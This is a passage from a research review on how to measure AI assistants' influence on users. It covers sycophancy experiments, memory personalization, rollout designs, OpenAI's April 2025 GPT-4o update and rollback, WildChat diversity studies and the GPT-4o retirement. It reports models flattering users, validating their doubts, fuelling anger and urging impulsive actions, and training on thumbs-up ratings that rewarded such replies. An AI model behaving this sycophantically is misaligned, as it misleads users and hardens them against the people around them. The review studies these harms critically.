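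The Reddit result is weaker evidence of bias towards the user than it seems. The models had to answer with only a verdict, and the forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with 50% of them. A rate of 51% could therefore reflect poor judgment instead of bias. Testing the models on posts where the forum had sided with the poster would help to distinguish the two. The results on advice don't have this problem, because the human rate there was neither zero nor fixed in advance, and the models went well beyond it.

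### What flattery does to a quarrel

In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves about 2.1 points more in the right on a seven-point scale in one experiment, and 1.6 in the other, than those who read the criticism. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.3 and 1.0 points.

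The effects were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.5 points, in the live chats about people's own conflicts, which are the better guide to real use. The smaller effects make sense because people remember much more about their own quarrels than a short description could include.

Changing the tone of the reply made no detectable difference to these judgments. Neither did telling people that a human had written it, although they rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI. Making an assistant sound less human, or reminding users that it is a machine, may therefore not protect them from flattery.

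After the live chats, people rated the sycophantic model's replies higher and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore make replies that harden people against their relatives more common, whether or not the change in belief caused the higher ratings.

### Flattery compared with a neutral reply

These experiments had no neutral version, which is a serious gap. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told the sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other model to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They compared the two groups after the chat. If people scored 5 after flattery and 4 after criticism, the difference could come from the flattery, the criticism or both, depending on their starting score.

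*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Instructions alone didn't make the neutral version neutral enough, so a second model edited its replies to remove any remaining validation.

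People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. But they spent about as much time with other people, and the three versions of the AI didn't differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that effortless understanding from an AI makes human company seem worse by comparison. People's answers fit this idea but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't randomize how understood anyone felt.

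Comparisons with neutral conversations also suggest that a good part of Cheng's one-point difference came from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The sycophantic model left people more certain of their views than the challenging model did, but not significantly more certain than the neutral model did. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

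Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. If so, a neutral model is itself mildly flattering, and comparing it with a sycophantic one understates the effect of flattery. The two teams also asked different questions, one about feeling certain and the other about feeling in the right, which are not quite the same. A trial that included all three versions and measured how far people thought they were in the right, both before and after the chat, would settle most of this.

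The preference for flattery held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

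### Five days with a personalized assistant

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations or draw on a profile of the user. This personalization might make them more influential, because they can fit their replies to the person. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this by analysing data from 992 people who had talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model received summaries of each person's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile based on a long survey that everyone had completed beforehand. In the control group, it received no personal information.

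People in all three groups came to feel closer to the model, by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first and fifth sessions. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and they told it more about themselves. By the end, they were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or share intimate information with one.

Closeness rose at much the same rate in the control group, which had no memory feature, so it would be a mistake to credit these changes to memory. A company that launched such a feature and only surveyed its users before and after could easily have made that mistake. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes shared by both groups to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But as in the OpenAI–MIT trial, everyone talked to a chatbot, so some of the shared changes could have happened without one.

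Personalization itself had few effects. People clearly noticed it, but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the model, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory did not affect how much people liked the model, though it made the model seem slightly more like a friend.

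The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster when their model remembered earlier conversations, but these people did not report that their conversations were more intimate. This is worth following up because a questionnaire would miss such a change. However, the result was exploratory and came from one of many comparisons, with no correction for their number.

Differences between system prompts can also affect a trial's results, apart from the personalization being tested. After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than people in the control group, even though one of the personalized models was supposed to draw on earlier conversations and had none yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions on how to personalize, which the control model didn't have, may have changed that model's replies. A better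 control would have had instructions of the same length and tone but no personal information.

### From a tested dose to a real product

In all of these trials, the researchers put the behaviour into the model themselves, so the results don't show that any company's training produced it or that a deployed assistant has it at the strength tested.

Two of the teams compared their doses with existing models. Kirk and colleagues scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28. The table above compares doses that averaged 0.75 and −0.75, a gap of 1.5 units. If the effect were linear, going from 0 to 0.28 would add about 1 point to people's sadness at the end of the week, instead of 6. It isn't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but the effect of an ordinary product is probably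 much smaller than the headline figures.

Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so its level of sycophancy was realistic. Their critical model was unrealistic, because hardly any product tells users that their behaviour is morally unacceptable. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

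These comparisons mostly used single replies to test questions. A deployed assistant also has its company's system prompt and sometimes months of memory, and it may become more agreeable as a conversation goes on. Only tests on the product itself, in conversations of realistic length, would show how strong the behaviour is for its users.

Even an exact measurement of the behaviour's strength wouldn't reveal where it came from. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why current models are so sociable. Their dose-response curve fits this explanation, because the median model is moving towards the point where people find it most engaging. But companies could also have moved their models towards that point by making them friendly on purpose.

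## Comparing users across model versions

Companies change how their assistants behave every few months, and most users keep using them afterward. Each model update is therefore a natural experiment, a change in people's circumstances that researchers can learn from but didn't arrange. If users' beliefs or moods shift just after an update, the new version may be the cause.

Unlike the trials above, an update involves a real product at its real strength, and it reaches the heaviest users. But it is hard to find a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the update.

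### Randomized A/B tests

An A/B test gives the clearest comparison. The company gives the new version to randomly chosen users and leaves the rest on the old one. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind before launching a ChatGPT update, and compares the groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures don't show whether users changed, but the company could find out by also sending both groups a short survey about their beliefs or mood.

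A large company could detect effects that are far too small or rare for an ordinary trial to find. As calculated earlier, detecting a one-point shift confined to 2% of users would take close to 90,000 people in each group. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the two groups together would make up 0.036% of them. If one person in 20 answered the survey, the company would have to invite 3.6 million people.

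These tests are often too short to detect slow changes, such as growing loneliness, because they end when the company releases the update to everyone. A company can extend the test by keeping a small random group on the old version, provided that version isn't known to be harmful.

### Staggered rollouts

A company may release an update to one country or one type of customer before the others. The people who get it early may differ from the rest in ways that would make a direct comparison misleading. Difference-in-differences partly corrects for this by taking the change in the group that got the update and subtracting the change over the same period in a group that didn't.

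In a hypothetical example, a company gives some users an update and withdraws it a month later. Every month, the company asks all users to rate, from 0 to 100, how right they were in their latest quarrel.

| Average answer | A month before the update | Just before the update | A month after the update | A month after the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who got the update | 38 | 40 | 46 | 44 |
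| Users not yet updated | 39 | 41 | 43 | 45 |

The estimated effect of the update is

(46 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 4 points

Measuring only the change among users who got the update would give an estimate of 6 points, which includes the 2 points by which everyone was drifting. Comparing the two groups only after the update would give 3 points, because the users who got it started a point lower.

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, but the company can check whether the groups changed by the same amount before the update. In the table, both rose by 2 points in the month before it, which supports the assumption. If the updated users had started at 36 instead of 38, they would already have been gaining 2 points a month on the others, and half of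 the estimated effect could have been a continuation of that trend. Even if the earlier trends were parallel, they could diverge later, for example if an election in the country that got the update first affected only its users.

After the rollback, the updated users are one point below the others, as they were at the start. Some other event could explain the rise only if it began with the update and ended with the rollback. If the updated users had stayed 3 points ahead, the result would be harder to interpret, since a changed belief can outlast the conversation that changed it. Rollbacks are therefore better for testing effects on mood, which fade quickly, than effects on beliefs.

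A staged rollout can also give misleading results if researchers use people who already have the update as the comparison group. Suppose an update raises scores by 4 points in the first month and 3 more in the second. In February, a group that just got the update gains 4 points, while a group that got it in January gains 3. Comparing the two gives an effect of 1 point, when the true first-month effect is 4. Researchers should compare each new group only with people who haven't yet received the update. They should also keep surveying people who leave after an update, since those who leave may differ from those who stay.

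### A break at the release date

If everyone gets the update on the same day, there is no comparison group. Researchers can then only ask whether the average outcome departs from its earlier path at the release. The usual model is

outcome = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − release date)

where t is the date and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The old trend is b, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the slope.

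This is the weakest of the three designs because other events around the release can produce the same break. News coverage of a new model may change people's moods or bring in different users. A gradual effect is especially hard to detect because it may look like an ordinary change in the trend.

All three designs measure the effect of the whole update. An update usually includes many changes, so finding that it influenced users would not show which change was responsible, or whether it was a reward based on user feedback.

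### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows that a company's tests can look favourable even when an assistant has become more sycophantic. OpenAI says it developed several changes separately, including ways to use more user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each looked beneficial by itself. It then combined them in one model, trained partly on an added reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

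Before launch, the combined model generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. It chose to go by the favourable results despite the testers' doubts, and launched the update.

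The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included the same kind of ratings that the update had used as a reward. If the new reward worked, ratings should have improved whether replies had become more useful or more flattering. Better ratings in an A/B test therefore can't show that an update is harmless.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

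The case is strong evidence that an update can worsen a deployed assistant's behaviour in ways that could influence users. OpenAI said the new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had little reason to exaggerate this.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI could see the training process, so its assessment deserves some weight. But a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the new reward would have tested that assessment, and OpenAI did not publish one.

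The system prompt had changed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a user known as Pliny had compared the prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one told GPT-4o to try to "match the user's vibe", while the later one warned against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Researchers who found that users had changed would therefore have had to separate the effects of the prompt from those of training.

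OpenAI's two accounts omit the size, length and numerical results of the A/B test, and they report no measurements of users' beliefs, moods or preferences before and after the update. Everyone had the new model for only three or four days, which is probably too short to affect loneliness but long enough to affect a quarrel. In Cheng's experiment, eight turns of conversation were enough. The A/B test created two comparable groups, and a survey of both could have shown whether the model influenced people.

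OpenAI's promised remedies mostly concern the model. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Rewarding long-term satisfaction could discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it isn't obviously safer, because it would also reward a model for effects on users that take weeks to appear, including making them more dependent on it.

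### Falling diversity in WildChat

Outside researchers can't run A/B tests on ChatGPT, but they can look for changes in public chat logs. The largest suitable collection is WildChat, which contains conversations people had with OpenAI's models through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses it to test whether people's messages became less diverse when the site switched to a newer version of GPT.

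Their hypothesis describes a feedback loop. A model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from people whose beliefs it has reinforced. Users treat the model as an independent source although it is partly returning their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. In a simplified mathematical version with one model and N − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief if

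(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the model trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the model. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. The equation assumes that users never talk to one another, and it leaves out forces such as fact-checking that could break the loop.

Even if such a loop exists, the model may not have learned to influence users. It could be reinforcing beliefs because it absorbed them, without having been rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

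To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They concentrated on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then measured how far apart the concepts in people's messages were:

diversity = 1 − log(E[T / S]) / log(T)

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and S is the number in the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from the messages. E is the average over such pairs. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000, the diversity is 0.5. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

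The researchers fitted curves before and after each switch and tested for a change in slope, which is d in the equation for a break in a trend. They had enough data for three switches, one between versions of GPT-4 and two between versions of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, diversity turned significantly downwards after all three.

Other results were less consistent. Over the whole year, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with a loop that steadily narrows what people think about. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six diversity measures fell significantly, and one rose, though not significantly (p = 0.06). Qiu and colleagues call that result ambiguous and describe their evidence as early-stage.

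The most serious objection is that the mix of users may have changed. Suppose a site receives 1,000 messages a day, spread evenly over 100 topics. The chance that two random messages are about different topics is 99%. A new version then attracts people who together send another 500 messages a day, all on one of those topics. The chance falls to 88%, although none of the original users has changed.

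Qiu and colleagues argue that most confounding factors change smoothly and so wouldn't cause a sudden bend in the trend on the day the model changes. This argument works for slow trends, such as the spread of AI to new groups of people. It works less well for the mix of users, because a better model can attract people or lead them to use the site for different tasks.

They also ran a better test, which compared each of the most active 1% of users with their own earlier messages. Diversity fell with successive versions on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the one on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). This analysis removes fixed differences between users, so a change in the mix of users can't easily explain the falls. However, it covers only very active users, who may have started bringing different tasks to a newer model.

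Even a real fall in diversity would be only indirect evidence of influence, because the measure captures what people write about rather than what they believe. Someone who finds that a new version drafts sermons well may mention religion in every conversation without any change in faith. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomized trials, run either by companies or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

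### Users who chose to switch

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used the same logs to study how people phrase their requests, separately from what they ask for. Within about five conversations, most people had settled on a few kinds of phrasing, two to four on average, and they mostly kept to these even when they brought new tasks.

The researchers then looked at 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 on the site and chose to try GPT-4 when it became available. They converted the person's phrasing in each conversation into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between conversations, with 0 meaning identical phrasing. Distances among each person's last few conversations with GPT-3.5 were mostly near zero. Distances between those conversations and the person's first few with GPT-4 centred on 0.1 to 0.2, so their phrasing varied about as much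 as a new user's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶), and Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a return to exploration.

This is consistent with the fall in diversity that Qiu and colleagues found, because people can use more varied phrasing while writing about a narrower range of subjects. But the two results show that "users became less diverse after an update" is too broad a conclusion to draw from WildChat.

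Part of the difference may come from how far apart the compared conversations are. Two conversations chosen from a person's last five with GPT-3.5 are on average two conversations apart, while one from those five and one from the first five with GPT-4 are on average five apart. Phrasing that drifts slowly would therefore look more varied across the switch even if the switch had no effect. Applying the same calculation to people who stayed with GPT-3.5, at an arbitrary point in their histories, would show how much of the difference drift explains.

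These people also decided when to switch. Someone might try GPT-4 because he has a new kind of task. Zhu and colleagues found that people phrase requests differently for different tasks, especially when they want emotional support, so the task could explain both the switch and the new phrasing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't answer causal questions with their data.

### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

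In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, so most ChatGPT users had no choice about switching. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (2025) describes users who felt they had lost a companion without warning. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less agreeable and, according to VentureBeat, reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

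The large, sudden fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was a chance to learn how sycophancy affects people. If flattery had been making users surer of themselves in quarrels, for example, that effect might have faded over the following weeks. But almost everyone moved to GPT-5 at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. The users who later went back to GPT-4o were the ones who missed it most, so they don't represent everyone else.

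Researchers could avoid that problem by comparing all paying users, who could return to GPT-4o, with all free users, who couldn't. But the effect would be heavily diluted. If 5% of paying users returned and GPT-4o changed each of their scores by 4 points, the average for paying users would change by only 0.2 points. Paying and free users may also have been on different trends.

In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). A person recorded as a GPT-4o user might therefore have had many of their most emotional conversations with another model. Sorting people by the model that answered wouldn't fix the comparison. The model that received the emotional conversations would seem to have more distressed users simply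 because the system sent those users to it.

Outsiders also can't tell when a model changes. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, says that OpenAI frequently changed GPT-5's instructions and settings without documenting the changes. He limited his study to the first 48 hours so that it wouldn't combine reactions to several versions.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. A company could compare how these users fared with how everyone else did over the same weeks. But people who had kept using an old model for six months are so unusual that it would be hard to believe the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

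Researchers can still study some of GPT-4o's effects by randomly assigning volunteers to it or to a newer model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) explains that the retired models remain available through the API, its service for developers. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were using the API to keep their own version of GPT-4o running. But according to Wu, on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match ChatGPT's, and the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't run a trial with the model people were using in 2025.

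### How users reacted

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts. They compared the 30 days before and after two updates: the launch of GPT-5, and a 2023 change to Replika that removed erotic roleplay. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum. Many people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about this kind of loss, about 15% on the ChatGPT forum and 20% on the Replika forum also mentioned mental health.

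The rise was large and followed the updates closely, so the updates very probably caused it. But the rise doesn't show how many users were upset, because an update also affects who posts. If a forum has 1,000 posts a month and 200 are negative, 194 extra complaints from people who had never posted before would raise the negative share from 20% to 33%. De Freitas also points out that people who post on Reddit may be heavier users than most.

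Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted them by the reasons people gave, and a post could have two reasons. Of the 22,879 posts with an explicit reason, 37% referred to trust or a continuing relationship, 31% to GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, 29% to users' rights, and 28% to the lack of an adequate substitute. So not everyone who wanted to keep the model was grieving for it. In a smaller study of 1,482 #Keep4o posts, reported by The Decoder, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a friend.

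The results also depend on whose posts researchers read. In Naito's sample of 150 posts from the first two days, 78% of the Japanese posts expressed emotional attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. He attributes the difference to culture, but it could also reflect who uses each platform, which he didn't adjust for.

### What had changed in the models

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 emotional scenarios, such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager disclosing self-harm. They ran each ten-turn conversation five times per model, which produced 2,100 replies. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

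Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. However, GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In the scenario with the teenager, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman's test is too limited to establish their conclusion that users were wrong about empathy. They told every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in how warm each one is by default. Most scores were close to the maximum, leaving little room for one model to stand out. The scoring tool belongs to a company founded by one of the researchers, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts. They also tested GPT-5-mini through the API, while many protesters were comparing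 GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

Another possibility is that users missed being agreed with and called it empathy. By OpenAI's own figures, sycophancy fell sharply, and in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the sycophantic model often said that it understood them best. A test of empathy alone wouldn't detect this.

### Why distress doesn't reveal its cause

People who grieve when a company withdraws a model were evidently attached to it, but their grief doesn't show how they became attached. Training on users' ratings could have produced the attachment, but so could a decision to make GPT-4o warm, or a tendency for lonely people to use it most. De Freitas suspects that both users' circumstances and the design of the apps play a part.

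Familiarity alone could also have made users attached to GPT-4o. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people came to feel closer to the model even when it remembered nothing about them. Many GPT-4o users had been talking to it for more than a year. The way OpenAI removed the model may have added to their distress, since people can be angry at losing a choice even if they cared little about the option they lost.

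A company could separate some of these causes by randomizing when users lose an old model. If half of them lost it in February and half in May, a survey in March would show how the loss affected people. It wouldn't show how they had become attached, because everyone in the study would have used the same model beforehand. To learn that, researchers have to vary the assistant before the attachment forms, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. Their results make it likely that warmth contributed to people's attachment to GPT-4o. To find out whether user ratings made GPT-4o so warm, researchers would have to compare its training checkpoints, or versions trained with different rewards.

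## Separating influence from users choosing assistants that suit them

Suppose 500 people hold view A and 500 hold view B, and each person uses one of two assistants, one leaning towards A and the other towards B. If 70% of each group picks the assistant that leans its way, each assistant has 350 users who share its leaning and 150 who don't. So 70% of users agree with their assistant, although neither assistant has changed anyone's mind.

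Now suppose that a coin toss decides who gets which assistant. Each assistant starts with about 250 users who share its view and 250 who don't. If it converts 40% of the users who disagree, 100 people change sides, and it also ends up with 350 who share its view and 150 who don't. A survey of current users would find the same 70% agreement in both cases. The totals would match too, since 500 people would still hold each view.

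### What else to record

Users can also leave an assistant they disagree with. If people again start with an assistant at random, and 40% of those who disagree with theirs switch to the other one, each assistant loses 100 users who disagree with it and gains 100 who agree. As before, 70% of each assistant's users then agree with it.

| | People chose by view | Assistants converted people | Dissenters swapped assistants |
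|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with their assistant at first use | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Agree with their assistant now | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| People who changed their view | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| People who changed assistant | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Asking people about their views when they first use an assistant shows whether they sorted themselves at the start, but not whether a later shift among users came from people changing their views or from people with different views replacing those who left. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow each person, including those who stop using the assistant. A company that surveys only its current users misses the people who left. An outside panel that asks people every few months which assistant they use can keep following them after they leave.

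Even if a person's views move towards an assistant's after they start using it, the assistant may not have caused the change. A woman who is drifting away from her party may choose an assistant because it has a reputation for leaning the other way. Her survey answers then move towards the assistant's view, as they would have done without it. A single survey on her first day wouldn't show that her views were already changing, but several surveys before that day might.

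### Breaking the link between view and assistant

Random assignment prevents users from choosing the assistant that suits them. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. The researchers decided who got which model, so Republicans couldn't choose the conservative one. They told nobody about the bias and asked for people's opinions before and after. The method depends on people staying with the assistant they get. They will for one conversation, but over six months many would go back to the one they prefer.

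A model update does something similar in a real product by switching everyone at once, provided that few people leave because of it.

A simpler check compares newcomers with long-standing users. If 70% of newcomers already agree with the assistant, selection is enough to explain why 70% of long-standing users do. If only half of newcomers agree, the assistant may have changed people's minds, but departures could also explain the difference. If 1,000 newcomers are split evenly and, over the next year, 10% of those who agree and 50% of the rest leave, 450 who agree and 250 who don't will remain. Agreement will have risen from 50% to 64% even though nobody changed their mind. The comparison also assumes that this year's newcomers resemble those of earlier years, which is doubtful for a product that has spread as fast as ChatGPT.

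### Encouragement designs

Researchers often can't decide which assistant people use, but they can make one easier or cheaper to use. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose who gets the encouragement and leave the decision to each person. The trial proposed earlier would do this by paying heavy users to cut down. A free subscription would instead encourage people to use an assistant more.

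Say that a company offers a free month to a random half of a large group. Without the offer, 30% of people use the assistant. With it, 50% do, so use rises by 20 percentage points. At the end, people rate their agreement with some statement from 0 to 100, and the average is 50 without the offer and 51 with it. The effect of using the assistant is then

(51 − 50) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 5 points

The division works because the offer didn't change most people's behaviour. About 30% would have used the assistant anyway, and 50% didn't use it even when it was free. If the offer can affect beliefs only by getting people to use the assistant, these 80% contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. The entire one-point difference must then come from the other 20%, whose beliefs moved by an average of 5 points.

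As with the payments to heavy users, any other effect of the offer would distort the estimate, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies the error by five. If gratitude for the free month raised average agreement by half a point, only 2.5 of the 5 points would come from using the assistant. The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have used the assistant.

Here too, the estimate covers only the people whom the nudge moved. The design also needs a large sample. By the formula used earlier for the OpenAI–MIT trial, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 392 people per group if everyone complies, but 9,800 if the nudge moves only a fifth of them.

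### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomized 12,498 online appointments at a hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. Half of the patients received a link to a medical chatbot after booking, usually about a day before the visit, with a message encouraging them to use it. The others had no access to the chatbot.

Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits for which they had the link. Those who did were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so comparing them with everyone else would have mixed the chatbot's effect with differences in age and health. Comparing visits by whether patients were randomly offered the link avoids this problem. The share of visits that ended in a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower when patients had the link, whether or not they used it, against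 a baseline of 87%. Dividing by 0.171, the share of those visits where patients used the chatbot, gives a fall of 27 points among those who used it.

The effect was in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. The chatbot attached a caution to 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of mentions. The offer raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues trace the slant to safeguards that developers add partly to limit their legal risk. If they are right, this is incidental influence, because nobody rewarded the chatbot for changing what patients wanted.

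A fall of 27 points seems large for conversations that averaged little more than one message from the patient. The offer itself may have caused part of the fall, for example by prompting patients to look up drugs elsewhere. If it lowered prescriptions by 2 points whether or not people opened the chatbot, the effect of using the chatbot would be about 15 points. The 4.6-point figure is safer because it doesn't depend on whether the offer had an effect of its own.

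Nearly every trial in this field assumes that one person's assistant doesn't affect another person's outcome, and Chen and colleagues also checked this. They randomly assigned 62 of the 179 doctors to a group whose patients never got the link. Patients without access fared the same whether or not their doctor also saw patients with it, so the chatbot apparently didn't affect the control group through the doctors. Trials of political or moral beliefs would need a similar check, since people argue about such beliefs with their friends.

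### People who get the listener they chose

In ordinary life people choose their assistant, and it may have different effects on those who want it and those who don't. Even a perfect random assignment doesn't by itself show whether it does. Shi and colleagues studied this by asking people what they wanted before assigning them something at random.

In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional event from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then assigned each person a listener regardless of preference, told them which kind it was, and let the pair exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 944 people.

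People who had wanted an AI were 1.22 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, if they got one than if they got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI's advantage was only 0.52 points. In this second group, the AI had no statistically significant advantage in how much empathy people felt, how much they enjoyed the chat or how much they wanted to continue.

If everyone had simply received what they asked for, the researchers would have seen one number, the gap between contented AI users and people who talked to a human by choice. That gap was 1.30 points. The formula from the start of this report, which splits such a gap into the effect on the choosers and a difference that would exist anyway, gives

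1.30 = 1.22 + 0.08

The second term is almost zero, so the people who chose AI gained more from it than the others did and weren't just easier to please. A study of willing users would therefore estimate the benefit about correctly for those users, but would overestimate it more than twofold for people who had wanted a human. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic towards both groups, which suggests that the difference came from the people rather than the replies.

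### Who people want to talk to next time

Shi and colleagues also asked whether people would choose an AI or a human for their next emotional experience. Of those assigned to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The five-minute chat had changed people's preferences. Their original preferences can't explain the gap, because it appeared both among those who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

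The researchers conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But judging from their sample sizes, most of the gap between the groups probably came from the people who talked to a human instead. About 68% of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, so their preference barely changed. Among those who talked to a human, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%, and they had found the other person much less judgmental than they expected. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently, but the result seems to reflect the appeal of a kind stranger at least as much as the appeal of AI.

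The assignment also had some flaws. People who waited more than three minutes for a human partner went to the AI, and dropouts and technical faults removed more people from the human group.

Shi and colleagues looked for longer-term changes in the 28-day OpenAI–MIT trial. At the start and the end, participants picked whom they would like to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option. The share picking a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share picking a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the kind of conversation the researchers had assigned.

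| Assigned conversations | Would pick a chatbot, before and after | Would pick a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

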